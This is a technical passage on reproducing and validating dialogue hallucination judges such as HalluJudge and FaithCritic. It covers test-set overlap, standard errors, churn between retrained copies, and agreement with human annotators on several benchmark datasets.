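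Despite its name, the "dialogue_id" field in each example identifies a turn. Examples with the same value have the same snippet and history, but two turns from one conversation can have different values even though the later history contains the earlier one. A safer way to check for overlap is to group all examples whose histories open with the same message. This may occasionally merge two conversations that start alike, which does no harm.

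These groups allow a second split that keeps each conversation whole, with about 2,456 of the 4,094 for training and 1,638 for testing. A copy trained on the released split is the one to compare with the published scores. A copy trained on the second split better shows how the judge does on conversations it has never seen, and the drop in score between the two copies estimates how much the overlap helped.

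### When a copy is close enough

Luo and colleagues report 86.48% accuracy on the whole test set. This is an average of the accuracies on spontaneous and induced responses, with weights of 62.5% and 37.5%:

0.625 × 79.42 + 0.375 × 98.26 = 86.48

A retrained copy has to match the original judge's accuracy on spontaneous and induced responses separately. A copy that scored 81.4% on spontaneous responses and 95% on induced ones would have the same overall accuracy as the original but would be a noticeably different judge. On the spontaneous set, the copy also has to match the original's sensitivity and specificity, because a judge that passed every reply there would still be 76% accurate.

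| Measure | HalluJudge | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, both sets | 86.48% | 0.14 points |
| Accuracy, induced | 98.26% | 0.09 points |
| Accuracy, spontaneous | 79.42% | 0.21 points |
| Sensitivity, spontaneous | 18.1% | 0.41 points |
| Specificity, spontaneous | 98.4% | 0.07 points |

The sensitivity and specificity come from the calculation on Luo and colleagues' averages, not from the paper itself. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move with a different random sample of test responses. For an accuracy *a* on *n* responses it is

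√(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

This formula treats the 58,743 test responses as independent, but they come from 4,094 conversations, about 14 each. If a judge's verdicts on responses from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, the error is larger by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of responses per conversation and ρ is the correlation between whether one verdict is correct and whether another is. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the error from 0.14 to 0.22 points.

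These errors are the wrong yardstick for comparing a copy with the original, however. Both face the same test responses, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. The randomness of training matters more, and Luo and colleagues report only the average of their three runs. The spread has to come from the copies. If *k* copies have scores with a standard deviation *s*, and the original runs varied as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

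*s* √(1/3 + 1/*k*)

With five copies, a difference of more than about 2.0 *s* would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With three copies the limit is 3.5 *s*, because three copies give a poor estimate of *s*. Training five copies would take about 30 hours at one second per step, which seems worth it.

Besides passing this test, a copy must stay within a fixed limit based on what the judge is for, because when copies vary wildly, any difference looks like chance. On the spontaneous replies, a one-point change in specificity moves the measured hallucination rate by about 0.76 points, because 76% of the replies are faithful. A three-point change in sensitivity moves it by about 0.7 points. Luo and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 2.77% for GPT-4o and 3.14% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a difference of 0.37 points. A copy can place a new chatbot between those two only if its measured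 rates differ from the original judge's by much less than 0.37 points.

Those rates can also be saved for the final check. Luo and colleagues published them for 21 models, 17 of which have public weights, along with the prompt that produced the replies and the temperature, 1.0. Someone with a finished copy of the judge can generate new replies from a few of the 17, judge them with the copy, and compare the rates. With one reply for each of the 18,357 turns, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.25 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, whose rate is 13.38%. The models should include some that HalluJudge rarely flagged and some that it flagged often, because a copy with a lower threshold could match the published rates at one end of the range and not the other.

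The published rates are consistent with the test scores, which makes them a more credible target. The five models that wrote the spontaneous replies have an average published rate of 5.97%, and the calculated sensitivity and specificity imply that HalluJudge flags 5.5% of those replies.

Luo and colleagues also report that HalluJudge was 82.64% accurate on the 20,000 dialogue responses in HaluEval. It wasn't trained on them, so the way HalluDial was split can't have inflated this score directly.

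### Equal scores, different verdicts

Two judges can have identical scores and flag mostly different replies. For example, two judges could both have HalluJudge's sensitivity and specificity on spontaneous replies but make independent errors. In 1,000 replies, of which 237 are hallucinated, each would flag about 55, but only about 8 of these would be the same. The judges would still agree on 91% of all replies because both pass nearly everything, but the kappa between them would be only 0.09.

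Copies trained on the same data will agree far more than this, because they should find the same hallucinations easy and the same ones hard. Only an experiment can show how much more, and an older one suggests that it depends heavily on the test data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, on the inference dataset MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

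The copies had learned different shortcuts that worked equally well on the familiar questions. A judge trained on HalluDial could do the same, because recognising GPT-4's style and checking the reply against the snippet both lead to the right label on the induced set. Two copies could each score 98% there while relying on style to different degrees. They could then give quite different hallucination rates for a chatbot with a new style.

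A Llama-based judge may vary less between runs than those BERT classifiers. BERT's final layer starts from random numbers in every run, whereas HalluJudge reuses the layer that Llama 2 already uses to predict words. If the training files stay the same and all the weights are trained, the seed mostly changes the order of the examples. The differences between runs are still worth measuring.

Churn is the share of responses on which two versions of a model give different verdicts. Luo and colleagues describe no file of HalluJudge's verdicts in their repository, so nobody outside the group can measure churn between a copy and the original. The best available substitute is churn between two copies, which is probably an underestimate because the copies share a prompt and a loss that the original may not have used.

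The easy induced responses in the whole test set would hide churn, so it should also be measured separately on the spontaneous replies and on output from a newer chatbot. Raw agreement hides churn too, as the example with 91% agreement shows. The share of flags that two copies have in common is easier to interpret. If the copies often disagree, averaging their probabilities of "Yes" gives a steadier verdict than any single copy, but the average is a new judge with its own sensitivity and specificity.

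### Practising on FaithCritic

FaithCritic offers a way to test the whole procedure, because both its recipe and its weights are public. A team can retrain it, compare its copies with the released judge response by response, and find out how close a retraining gets when the answer is known:

1. Run the released weights on the FaithCritic and BEGIN test sets and check that the accuracies come out near the published 86.5% and 71.6%.
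2. Train five copies with different seeds.
3. Measure the churn between each pair of copies, and between each copy and the released judge, on the same responses.
4. Repeat the measurement on HalluDial's spontaneous replies, which come from chatbots and not from crowd workers.

If the copies differ from the released judge about as much as they differ from each other, the retraining has succeeded as far as anyone can tell. If two copies typically disagree on 3% of responses but each disagrees with the released judge on 8%, something other than the seed is different. The likely cause here is the training settings, because the two published sets conflict. Comparing the copies with the released judge may also show which set was used to train it.

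The control can reveal a team's own mistakes, such as a wrong label or a badly formatted input, before they affect a copy of HalluJudge, which has nothing to be compared with. It can't show how far that copy is from the original, because a classifier with 355 million weights and a randomly initialized final layer may vary more between runs than a language model does.

### Problems with FaithCritic's files

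The example on McGill-NLP's page for the model loads it with `AutoModel`, which returns RoBERTa's lists of numbers for each token but omits the trained layer that turns them into a verdict. The example will probably stop with an error before returning anything, because it passes the model ordinary lists instead of PyTorch tensors. Fixing only that error produces thousands of numbers and no label. Adding a new final layer would be worse, because its verdicts would be random until it was trained. Dziri and colleagues use the right command in their repository, `AutoModelForSequenceClassification`, which also loads the trained layer.

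The labels also need checking, because the model returns two scores and their order determines which one means "hallucinated". McGill-NLP first uploaded the configuration file without readable label names and added them later. Someone with an early download, or with code that prints only the position of the higher score, could read every verdict backwards. Accuracy on the FaithCritic test set would then be about 13.5% instead of 86.5%, so the mistake is easy to notice on labelled data but much harder to notice on unlabelled replies from a new chatbot.

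FaithCritic's labels are probably the right way round, even though the scores that Yang and colleagues report for it differ greatly from HalluJudge's. On FaithDial, HalluJudge passed 86.9% of the replies that Llama-2-7B-chat wrote by always choosing the most probable word. FaithCritic's average score for the same replies, where higher is meant to be more faithful, was only 28.5. But FaithCritic gave 32.1 to a method that pushes the chatbot towards its source and 21.8 to one that adds randomness, and a separate measure of similarity to the source ranked the two methods in the same order. Reversed labels should have produced the opposite order, so the gap between the judges probably has another cause.

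Errors can also arise when rebuilding the training data. A single reply can have two labels, and the concert-tour reply in the repository is marked both "Hallucination" and "Entailment". Code that treats any reply with an "Entailment" label as faithful would misclassify every such partial hallucination. Lee and colleagues also made a two-class dataset from FaithDial, but they removed the generic and uncooperative replies before using the originals and the rewrites as separate examples. Their rule is reasonable, but FaithCritic used a different one. A rebuilt set should have about 14,000 hallucinated and 20,000 faithful examples.

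The target score has also changed. In the abstract of the first version of the FaithDial paper, from April 2022, FaithCritic's gain on BEGIN was 21.1 F1. In the current abstract it is 12.8 F1, although the table behind it reports accuracy. Dziri and colleagues uploaded the weights that July, after the first version and before a journal accepted the paper in September, so the scores to reproduce are the accuracies in the current table, not either F1 figure. BEGIN has changed too, so the test should use the copy linked from their repository. They also warn that the Hugging Face version of MNLI gives slightly different results from theirs.

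Dziri and colleagues tested their code with Python 3.8 and PyTorch 1.7.1, which are now old, and the code may need changes to run on newer versions. Running the released weights in both the old and the new setup and comparing the scores would show whether the software alone changes any verdicts.

### What to publish with a retrained judge

A retrained HalluJudge needs its own name. Two different tools already share the original one, and a third with unknown differences would make scores like those in Yang and colleagues' tables even harder to trace. A name that includes the team and the year would be enough. With the judge, the team should publish:

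- The weights from every run, with the seed for each. If storage is a problem, one run's weights and the verdicts from all of them would do.
- The exact version of the starting model, the full prompt, the tokens that count in the loss and how the program averages them, the number of examples per weight update, and the software versions.
- A list of which examples were in the training and test sets.
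- Sensitivity and specificity for each run, with spontaneous and induced responses kept apart, and the churn between runs.
- The threshold for flagging a response, the data used to choose it, and the rule for outputs that contain no clear verdict.
- The variants that the team tried and rejected, with their scores. A close match means less if it was the best of twenty attempts.
- The probability of "Yes" for every test response in every run.

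The training data's licence may also limit how a retrained judge can be used. McGill-NLP released FaithCritic under the permissive MIT licence, but Luo and colleagues released HalluDial under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. Whether a model counts as an adapted version of its training data is legally unsettled, so a company that wants to use a judge trained on HalluDial in a product should ask Luo and colleagues first.

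The last item on the list is probably the most useful for its size. Five runs on 58,743 test responses produce fewer than 300,000 numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. With such a file for the original HalluJudge, anyone could compare a retrained copy with the original response by response, even without the weights.

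## Testing agreement with annotators on other datasets

Luo and colleagues tested HalluJudge against labels from GPT-4, so a copy that matches it exactly could still disagree with people. Dziri and colleagues trained FaithCritic on human labels and also compared the hallucination rates based on its verdicts with those based on human ratings. In 10 of their 14 comparisons, the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

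### Single responses, rankings and rates

A judge can agree with annotators about single responses, about which of two chatbots hallucinates more, or about how often a chatbot hallucinates. Agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. If a judge reads *N* responses, misses *M* hallucinations and raises *A* false alarms, then

share of wrong verdicts = (*A* + *M*) / *N*

error in the reported rate = (*A* − *M*) / *N*

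A judge can report the correct hallucination rate and still be wrong about many replies, because misses and false alarms cancel out in the rate. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are hallucinated, and a judge flags 20 replies, only 8 of which are hallucinated. It reports the correct rate of 20%, but it is wrong about 24 replies and its kappa is only 0.25. Another judge that misses 8 hallucinations and raises no false alarms is wrong about only 8 replies, but it reports a rate of 12%.

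Whether a judge ranks chatbots correctly depends on how much its error in the hallucination rate varies between them. A judge that reports every rate 8 points too low still ranks them correctly. A judge puts two chatbots in the wrong order only if its errors on them differ by more than the true gap between their rates. Good chatbots tend to have similar rates, so a judge that ranked older chatbots correctly may misrank newer ones.

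A judge can also improve on average while getting worse on some responses. In *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) fine-tuned six small classifiers on FaithDial or DialFact, another dialogue dataset, and made 18 before-and-after comparisons. Macro F1 rose in all 18, by 1.3 to 60.3 points. But in each comparison, 3.1% to 12.5% of the audited examples went from a correct verdict to a wrong one. The audit covered only replies containing a pronoun whose meaning is clear from the conversation, so the share could be different in ordinary dialogue. A team that blocks individual replies should check which verdicts change before switching to a judge with a better score.

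### FaithCritic against human raters

Dziri and colleagues tested several versions of T5 and had three people rate 200 responses from each. The raters first decided whether a response made sense on its own, then whether the source supported it. They divided unsupported responses into hallucinated and generic ones.

Three of the versions use methods meant to reduce hallucination. CTRL adds control codes that steer replies towards the source. Loss truncation drops the training examples with the highest loss, since many of these are hallucinated. InfoNCE adds a loss that trains the model to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones.

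| Training data | Version of T5 | Test conversations | FaithCritic | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | Plain | FaithDial | 46.5% | 55.8% | −9.3 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CTRL | FaithDial | 45.2% | 44.2% | +1.0 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | Loss truncation | FaithDial | 41.4% | 42.5% | −1.1 |
| FaithDial | Plain | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% | −18.9 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia*, then FaithDial | Plain | FaithDial | 2.0% | 20.9% | −18.9 |
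| FaithDial | CTRL | FaithDial | 5.7% | 20.8% | −15.1 |
| FaithDial | Loss truncation | FaithDial | 4.0% | 24.2% | −20.2 |
| FaithDial | InfoNCE | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% | −18.5 |
| TopicalChat | Plain | TopicalChat | 95.0% | 71.4% | +23.6 |
| FaithDial | Plain | TopicalChat | 59.3% | 41.0% | +18.3 |
| CMU-DoG | Plain | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% | +27.1 |
| FaithDial | Plain | CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% | −26.6 |
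| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | Plain | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 57.9% | 48.0% | +9.9 |
| FaithDial | Plain | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 7.7% | 24.2% | −16.5 |

With 200 responses, the human rates have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points near 50% and 6 points near 20%. Chance could explain the two smallest differences but not the ones above 15 points. Rater disagreement is also an unlikely cause, because agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.79 and 0.85 on the three datasets other than FaithDial.

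The critic does better at ranking. On FaithDial's conversations, it puts 24 of the 28 pairs of chatbots in the same order as people. All four pairs it gets wrong are among the five chatbots trained on FaithDial, where it gets 6 of 10 pairs right and guessing would get 5. But the rates from human annotators differ by at most 4.3 points across these five, and the standard error of a difference is about 4 points, so the human ranking is unreliable too. Dziri and colleagues mark four of the five as significantly worse than the version with InfoNCE, including one at 20.8% against 19.9%, a difference of about two responses in 200.

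FaithCritic's errors are more serious in comparisons between datasets. According to FaithCritic, the plain T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinates nearly three times as often on TopicalChat as on CMU-DoG, but human annotators found slightly more hallucinations on CMU-DoG. For T5 trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, FaithCritic's hallucination rate is higher on the *Wizard of Wikipedia* test conversations than on FaithDial's, while the human rate is lower. The close matches near the top of the table may therefore be partly due to chance.

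Dziri and colleagues don't report how often the critic and the raters agreed on the same response, but the overall rates at which each found hallucinations limit the share the critic could have caught. The critic flagged 4.3% of the replies from the plain T5 trained on FaithDial, and people found hallucinations in 23.2%. Even if every flag was right, the critic caught at most 4.3 / 23.2, or 19%, of the hallucinations. For the version with InfoNCE, the limit is 7%. Both limits are far below what the critic's 71.6% accuracy on BEGIN would suggest.

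On TopicalChat the critic has the opposite problem and flags too many replies. It flagged 95.0% of the replies from the chatbot trained on that dataset, but people found no hallucination in 28.6% of all the chatbot's replies. At least 23.6% of all replies were therefore false alarms, and the critic passed at most about a sixth of the replies in which people found no hallucination.

Some of these false alarms may arise because the raters recorded generic replies separately, whereas FaithCritic has to classify them as either hallucinated or faithful. In the audit of the original dialogues, 12.7% of TopicalChat's replies were generic. If the chatbot produced generic replies at the same rate and the critic flagged them all as hallucinated, they would account for about half of the 23.6 points.

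### Whether writing style explains the errors

FaithCritic may pass replies partly because they resemble the writing of FaithDial's annotators. If so, its sensitivity should be lower for chatbots trained on FaithDial than for other chatbots. The published rates can help check whether its error rates change.

Suppose the critic had the same sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* for two chatbots whose true hallucination rates are *b*₁ and *b*₂. The rates it reports would then differ by

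(*s* + *c* − 1)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

The first factor can't exceed 1, so a judge with constant error rates can't widen the gap between two chatbots, but FaithCritic widens it on all four sets of conversations. The table compares the plain T5 trained on FaithDial with the one trained on the older dataset.

| Test conversations | Gap according to FaithCritic | Gap according to people |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 42.2 points | 32.6 points |
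| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 50.2 points | 23.8 points |
| TopicalChat | 35.7 points | 30.4 points |
| CMU-DoG | 73.7 points | 20.0 points |

The human gaps have a standard error of just under 5 points. Chance could explain the result on TopicalChat, and perhaps on FaithDial, but not the other two. The critic's error rates must therefore depend on the chatbot.

A style shortcut would produce this result, but subtler mistakes could too. A chatbot trained on faithful replies may make errors such as a wrong detail in an otherwise accurate paraphrase, which would be harder to catch than an invented hobby.

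A pattern among the five FaithDial-trained chatbots points more directly to style. Copied passages are partly a sign of hallucination in FaithCritic's training data, so the critic may have learned to suspect replies that share many words with the source. Dziri and colleagues measured this overlap with an F1 score for shared words:

| Version of T5 | Word overlap with source | FaithCritic | People |
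|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 55.8 | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Plain, *Wizard of Wikipedia* first | 57.5 | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Loss truncation | 59.1 | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Plain | 59.2 | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| CTRL | 62.2 | 5.7% | 20.8% |

Across the five chatbots, the critic's rate rises with each increase in overlap. It is highest for CTRL, although people found fewer hallucinations in CTRL's responses than in those of three of the other four. But five chatbots is a small sample, and the pattern doesn't extend to GPT-2 trained on FaithDial, which has less overlap (50.4) and a slightly higher rate (5.8%). GPT-2 is a weaker model, so its higher rate may be due to more actual hallucinations.

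Style probably contributes to the critic's low rates, but the TopicalChat result suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. If the critic classified every reply in the annotators' style as faithful, its hallucination rate for the FaithDial-trained chatbot should be too low on every dataset, but on TopicalChat it is 18.3 points too high. The sources there are much longer than those the critic trained on, which may make it harder for the critic to detect support for a reply. Length can't be the only other factor, because CMU-DoG's sources are also long and the critic's rate there is too low.

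### HalluJudge on HaluEval

Luo and colleagues tested HalluJudge outside its own dataset on HaluEval, which has three tasks with 20,000 examples each, half of the examples hallucinated. They compared HalluJudge with GPT-3.5-turbo and several open models.

| Task | HalluJudge, macro F1 | GPT-3.5-turbo, macro F1 | HalluJudge, accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 82.64 | 76.08 | 82.64% | 76.30% |
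| Question answering | 68.78 | 72.95 | 71.34% | 74.47% |
| Summarisation | 51.79 | Not reported | 59.54% | 58.53% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each task, so neither model is very useful on summaries. The comparison omits GPT-4, which did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on HalluDial. Luo and colleagues chose competitors with similar overall costs.

The published averages also show how much HalluJudge's accuracy differs between the two classes. On dialogue, its scores imply a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 85%. On question answering, it is right about nearly every example of one class but only 43% of the other. On summarisation, the figures are over 99% and 19%. For these two tasks, Luo and colleagues report only averages over the classes, which would be the same if the classes were swapped, so they don't show whether HalluJudge misses most hallucinations or flags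 most faithful answers. Missing hallucinations seems more likely, because HalluJudge rarely flags ordinary replies in HalluDial.

HaluEval is a limited test of Luo and colleagues' conclusion that HalluJudge generalises robustly, because ChatGPT wrote the dataset's hallucinations on request, just as GPT-4 wrote HalluDial's induced ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about spontaneous hallucinations, the type on which HalluJudge fails in its own dataset. They also don't measure agreement with annotators, because HaluEval's labels record what ChatGPT was told to write.

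The dialogue result shows that induced hallucinations aren't all alike. HalluJudge's balanced accuracy is 98.6% on HalluDial's induced set and 82.6% on HaluEval's dialogues. The two sets differ in the model that wrote the hallucinations, the prompts and the underlying conversations. A judge that had learned patterns specific to GPT-4's writing would be less accurate on another model's, but the differences in prompts and conversations could also lower accuracy.

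### Newer tests with human labels

Three newer datasets have human labels on text that chatbots wrote without being told to hallucinate. Their creators didn't test FaithCritic or HalluJudge, but for two of the datasets, they compared trained judges with prompted ones. The F1 scores below can't be compared between rows, because annotators labeled different things in each dataset.

| Dataset | What annotators labelled | Kappa between annotators | Best prompted judge, F1 | Best trained judge, F1 |
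|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthenHallu | Replies in real conversations | 0.591 | 64.3 | None tested |
| FineDialFact, HybriDialogue part | Single facts | 0.615 | 75.0 | 70.7 |
| FineDialFact, OpenDialKG part | Single facts | 0.633 | 86.2 | 83.5 |
| DetectorEval | Passages in legal chats | Not reported | 68.9 | 46.5 |

**AuthenHallu** comes from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. It contains 400 conversations that members of the public had with chatbots in 2023, each with two questions and two replies. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%).

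These conversations have no source text. A reply counts as hallucinated if it conflicts with known facts (157 replies), with the user's request (85) or with the earlier conversation (9). In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the chatbot explains what the drug is. The annotators marked this as a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question. FaithCritic and HalluJudge both need a snippet, so neither could run on this dataset without changes.

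All six judges in the test were open models that received instructions but no examples. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 63.9, or 64.3 when it was also given the first exchange before judging the second. The extra context lowered F1 for the other five. Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 47.8. Mistral-7B scored below that baseline, at 38.5, and three other models scored only 3 or 4 points above it. Majority votes among the models didn't beat Qwen-3-32B, which suggests the models tend to make the same mistakes.

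The annotators' average F1 against each other was 73.8, about 10 points higher than the best judge's. Kappa was about 0.47 for Qwen-3-32B, calculated from its precision and recall without context, and 0.591 for the annotators. The human figures come from the first 200 conversations, which three people labelled. One person labelled the other 200 alone, and nobody measured how reliable those labels are.

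**FineDialFact** (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of partly supported replies by labelling individual facts. The researchers had language models answer questions from two dialogue datasets, OpenDialKG and HybriDialogue, and mixed in some of the original replies. Another model split each reply into statements with one fact each. Annotators compared 1,000 of these statements with passages from Wikipedia and the conversation, and labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

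The best prompted judge was GPT-4o, which was given worked examples and reasoned before answering. It had an F1 of 0.75 on HybriDialogue, averaged over the three labels. The conference version of *FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best score as 0.74.

The trained judge was Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 3,000 OpenDialKG examples with labels and reasoning from GPT-4o. On HybriDialogue, its F1 was lower, at 0.707, but its accuracy was slightly higher (81.4% against 80.4%), as was its kappa with the human labels (0.662 against 0.653). The accuracy gap is five statements out of 500, so the two judges are about equally good. The trained judge probably lost F1 on refuted statements, which make up 11% of the HybriDialogue part but count for a third of the average F1.

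The judge was not trained on HybriDialogue, so its F1 there tests how well its training transfers. It scored 12.8 points lower than on OpenDialKG. GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, scored 11.2 points lower, so most of the judge's drop seems to come from HybriDialogue being harder.

A judge that scores well on single facts can still do poorly on whole replies. If it wrongly flags 5% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of faithful replies that contain five facts. The labels can also be stricter than a user would be. One reply gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000, while the source gives 80,698. The reference label is "refuted", so a judge that accepted the figure as reasonable rounding was marked wrong.

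**DetectorEval** consists of 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises consumers in India. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, built it to test a prompted judge, also called HalluDetect, which works in several steps:

1. It retrieves twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used and summarises the conversation so far.
2. A language model lists the statements that the documents and the summary don't support.
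3. The model scores each statement from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4.

| Judge | Type | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | Prompted | 54.3 | 94.3 | 68.9 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | Prompted | 54.6 | 80.6 | 65.1 |
| LettuceDetect | Trained | 30.6 | 96.9 | 46.5 |
| HHEM 2.1 | Trained | 27.9 | 98.4 | 43.5 |

One of the two trained judges, HHEM, comes from Vectara, the company with the public leaderboard. Both judges found nearly all the hallucinations, but about seven in ten of their flags were wrong. They flag suggestions, follow-up questions and common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicines. Anaokar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training on single questions and answers.

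Part of the gap again comes from different rules about what counts as a hallucination. FaithDial's annotators would probably count an unsupported opinion about a doctor, whereas HalluDetect's severity filter is meant to remove such remarks. The trained judges might score better against stricter labels.

The comparison may also favour HalluDetect. Anaokar and colleagues write in one passage that annotators used HalluDetect to flag hallucinations in the dataset, but in an appendix they write that legal experts annotated the conversations and language researchers later compared the judges' output with those annotations. If the annotators started from HalluDetect's list, they were more likely to overlook hallucinations it had missed, and the comparison would overstate its sensitivity.

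### Choosing a judge on some tasks and testing it on others

A judge chosen for its high agreement with annotators needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose it. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) used separate examples for choosing and testing the judge.

This work is about procedural hallucination, in which a chatbot departs from the steps it was supposed to follow, even if everything it says is true. For example, a booking assistant might confirm a flat viewing before asking which flat the user wants to see. Checking whether a source supports a chatbot's statements is a different task, but the validation method would work for either.

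The researchers first had 30 people judge 428 conversations from five tasks. Each person rated how well the assistant followed its instructions, then was told what deviation the researchers had supposedly introduced and said whether it was there. Some of these descriptions were false, to catch people who would agree with anything. No annotator saw two versions of the same conversation, since comparing them could have revealed the answer.

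Choosing and testing the judge then took four steps:

1. They assembled 13 candidates from five open-weight models, with different prompts and with or without extended reasoning.
2. They ranked the candidates by agreement with annotators on three tasks: booking hotels, reporting bank fraud and checking the weather.
3. They excluded Gemma4-31B, the model that had generated the conversations, so that it wouldn't be judging its own work. With reasoning switched on, it had been the best candidate.
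4. They froze the next best, Qwen3.6-35B, and tested it on the remaining two tasks, booking flights and planning parties.

The judge's agreement with annotators on whether the deviation was present was 0.71, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.59. Both figures are AC1 values. AC1 is related to kappa but behaves differently when one answer is very common. For example, if two people each say yes 90% of the time and agree on 85% of cases, chance agreement is 82% under kappa, which gives a score of 0.17, but 18% under AC1, which gives 0.82. So AC1 values can't be compared with the kappas for other datasets.

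Only 25 of the conversations from the two test tasks had more than one annotator, so the 95% interval for agreement between annotators is wide, running from 0.28 to 0.86. The judge appears to agree with annotators better than they agree with each other, but because of this uncertainty Burdisso and colleagues claim only that the judge is within the range of human agreement. The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 210 conversations.

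The same method would work for a hallucination judge, with datasets in place of tasks. A team could choose the judge's model, prompt and threshold using *Wizard of Wikipedia* and FaithDial, then test the judge unchanged on TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, where FaithCritic's errors were large and inconsistent. At least two people should label each test response, and the responses should come from several chatbots, including one trained on the same data as the judge.

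## Errors over conversation history, paraphrase and refusals

FaithCritic flagged 16.0% of a set of correct human-written answers, but only 0.6% of a weak chatbot's replies to the same questions. Human annotators judged that chatbot's replies correct in just 13% of the harder cases. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2024) got this result by editing FaithDial conversations so that the right answer depended on what the user had said earlier. FaithDial contains few such cases, so a good score on it can hide the problem. Judges also have trouble with replies that paraphrase the source or decline to answer. A team can test for all three problems by making small edits to existing examples.

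### Answers that depend on earlier turns

CHARP, short for Conversation History AwaReness Probing, contains 2,160 examples. Four annotators took 1,080 examples from FaithDial's validation set and made two versions of each. In the hard version, answering the user's last message requires reading the earlier turns. The easy version adds the missing information to the last message and changes nothing else. Each knowledge snippet combines a fact that answers the question with one that doesn't.

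In one example, the user says that their sister bakes for Ladurée in France, and later wonders whether she could work in a different country with great opportunities for bakers. According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries, while Germany has about 10,000 and bread is a significant part of its cuisine. The annotators answer that she could try moving to Germany, and give both facts about it. To reach this answer, a chatbot has to work out that France is excluded because the sister already works there. In the easy version, the user asks for a country "other than France".

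FLAN-base, a small chatbot fine-tuned on FaithDial, answered the hard version by giving the number of bakeries in both countries. The snippet supports everything in this reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question. The annotators' answer does, but it mentions a sister and recommends a move, and neither is in the snippet. FaithCritic reads only the snippet and the reply, so it has more reason to flag the annotators' answer than FLAN-base's.

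The chatbot with the 0.6% was GODEL-base, another small model fine-tuned on FaithDial. The annotators sorted its replies as follows:

| Human verdict on GODEL-base | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the user properly | 21% | 13% |
| Answers, but adds information from outside the snippet | 0% | 1% |
| Repeats the whole snippet, including the irrelevant fact | 34% | 36% |
| Repeats only the irrelevant fact | 32% | 31% |
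| Claims not to know, although the snippet has the answer | 7% | 12% |
| Mixes the two facts into something wrong | 6% | 7% |
| Other serious errors | 0% | 0% |

Most of these replies are useless, but they are faithful by FaithDial's definition, so FaithCritic correctly passed them. It failed on the replies that mix the two facts, for instance by stating that Germany has 34,000 bakeries. These replies and those that add outside information make up 8% of the hard set. FaithCritic flagged 0.6% of all replies, so it caught at most one in thirteen of these errors.

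The 16.0% is harder to interpret. The two versions of each example share their snippet and reference answer, so the figure covers 1,080 different answers. FaithCritic flagged about 173 of them. Some of these flags may be correct under FaithDial's strict rule, because the snippet doesn't entail "She could try moving to Germany". More of them would be false alarms under HalluDial's rule, which counts the user's statements as support.

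Writing style may also contribute. FaithCritic flags only 0.4% of FaithDial's reference answers, but the people who wrote those answers also wrote much of FaithCritic's training data, while four different people wrote CHARP's reference answers. A team could separate the effects of style and conversation history by deleting only the part of an answer that depends on the conversation. If the history was the problem, FaithCritic should accept the shortened answer "Bread is a significant part of German cuisine, with about 10,000 bakeries."

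One published example does suggest that the conversation history is a source of error. A user who likes the colour salmon says they might paint their new car that colour. The snippet contains a fact about Michelangelo and a remark that salmon's elegance enhances various items. ChatGPT calls salmon a great choice for the car, then mentions how long Michelangelo took to paint the Sistine Chapel. The annotators accepted this reply, but FaithCritic flagged it. According to Ghaddar and colleagues, this was mainly because the snippet doesn't mention painting a new car.

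In another experiment, GODEL-base received none of the conversation, not even the user's question. FaithCritic still gave the chatbot a perfect score on FaithDial's test set, flagging 0.0% of its replies, compared with 0.3% when the chatbot received the conversation.

### Judges that read the conversation

The obvious remedy is to give the judge the conversation history. Ghaddar and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort replies into the same seven categories that human annotators used. GPT-4-turbo's kappa with the annotators was 0.88 to 0.89 on replies from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and 0.84 to 0.92 across six chatbots. The annotators' kappa with each other, measured on a smaller sample, was 0.88 to 0.97.

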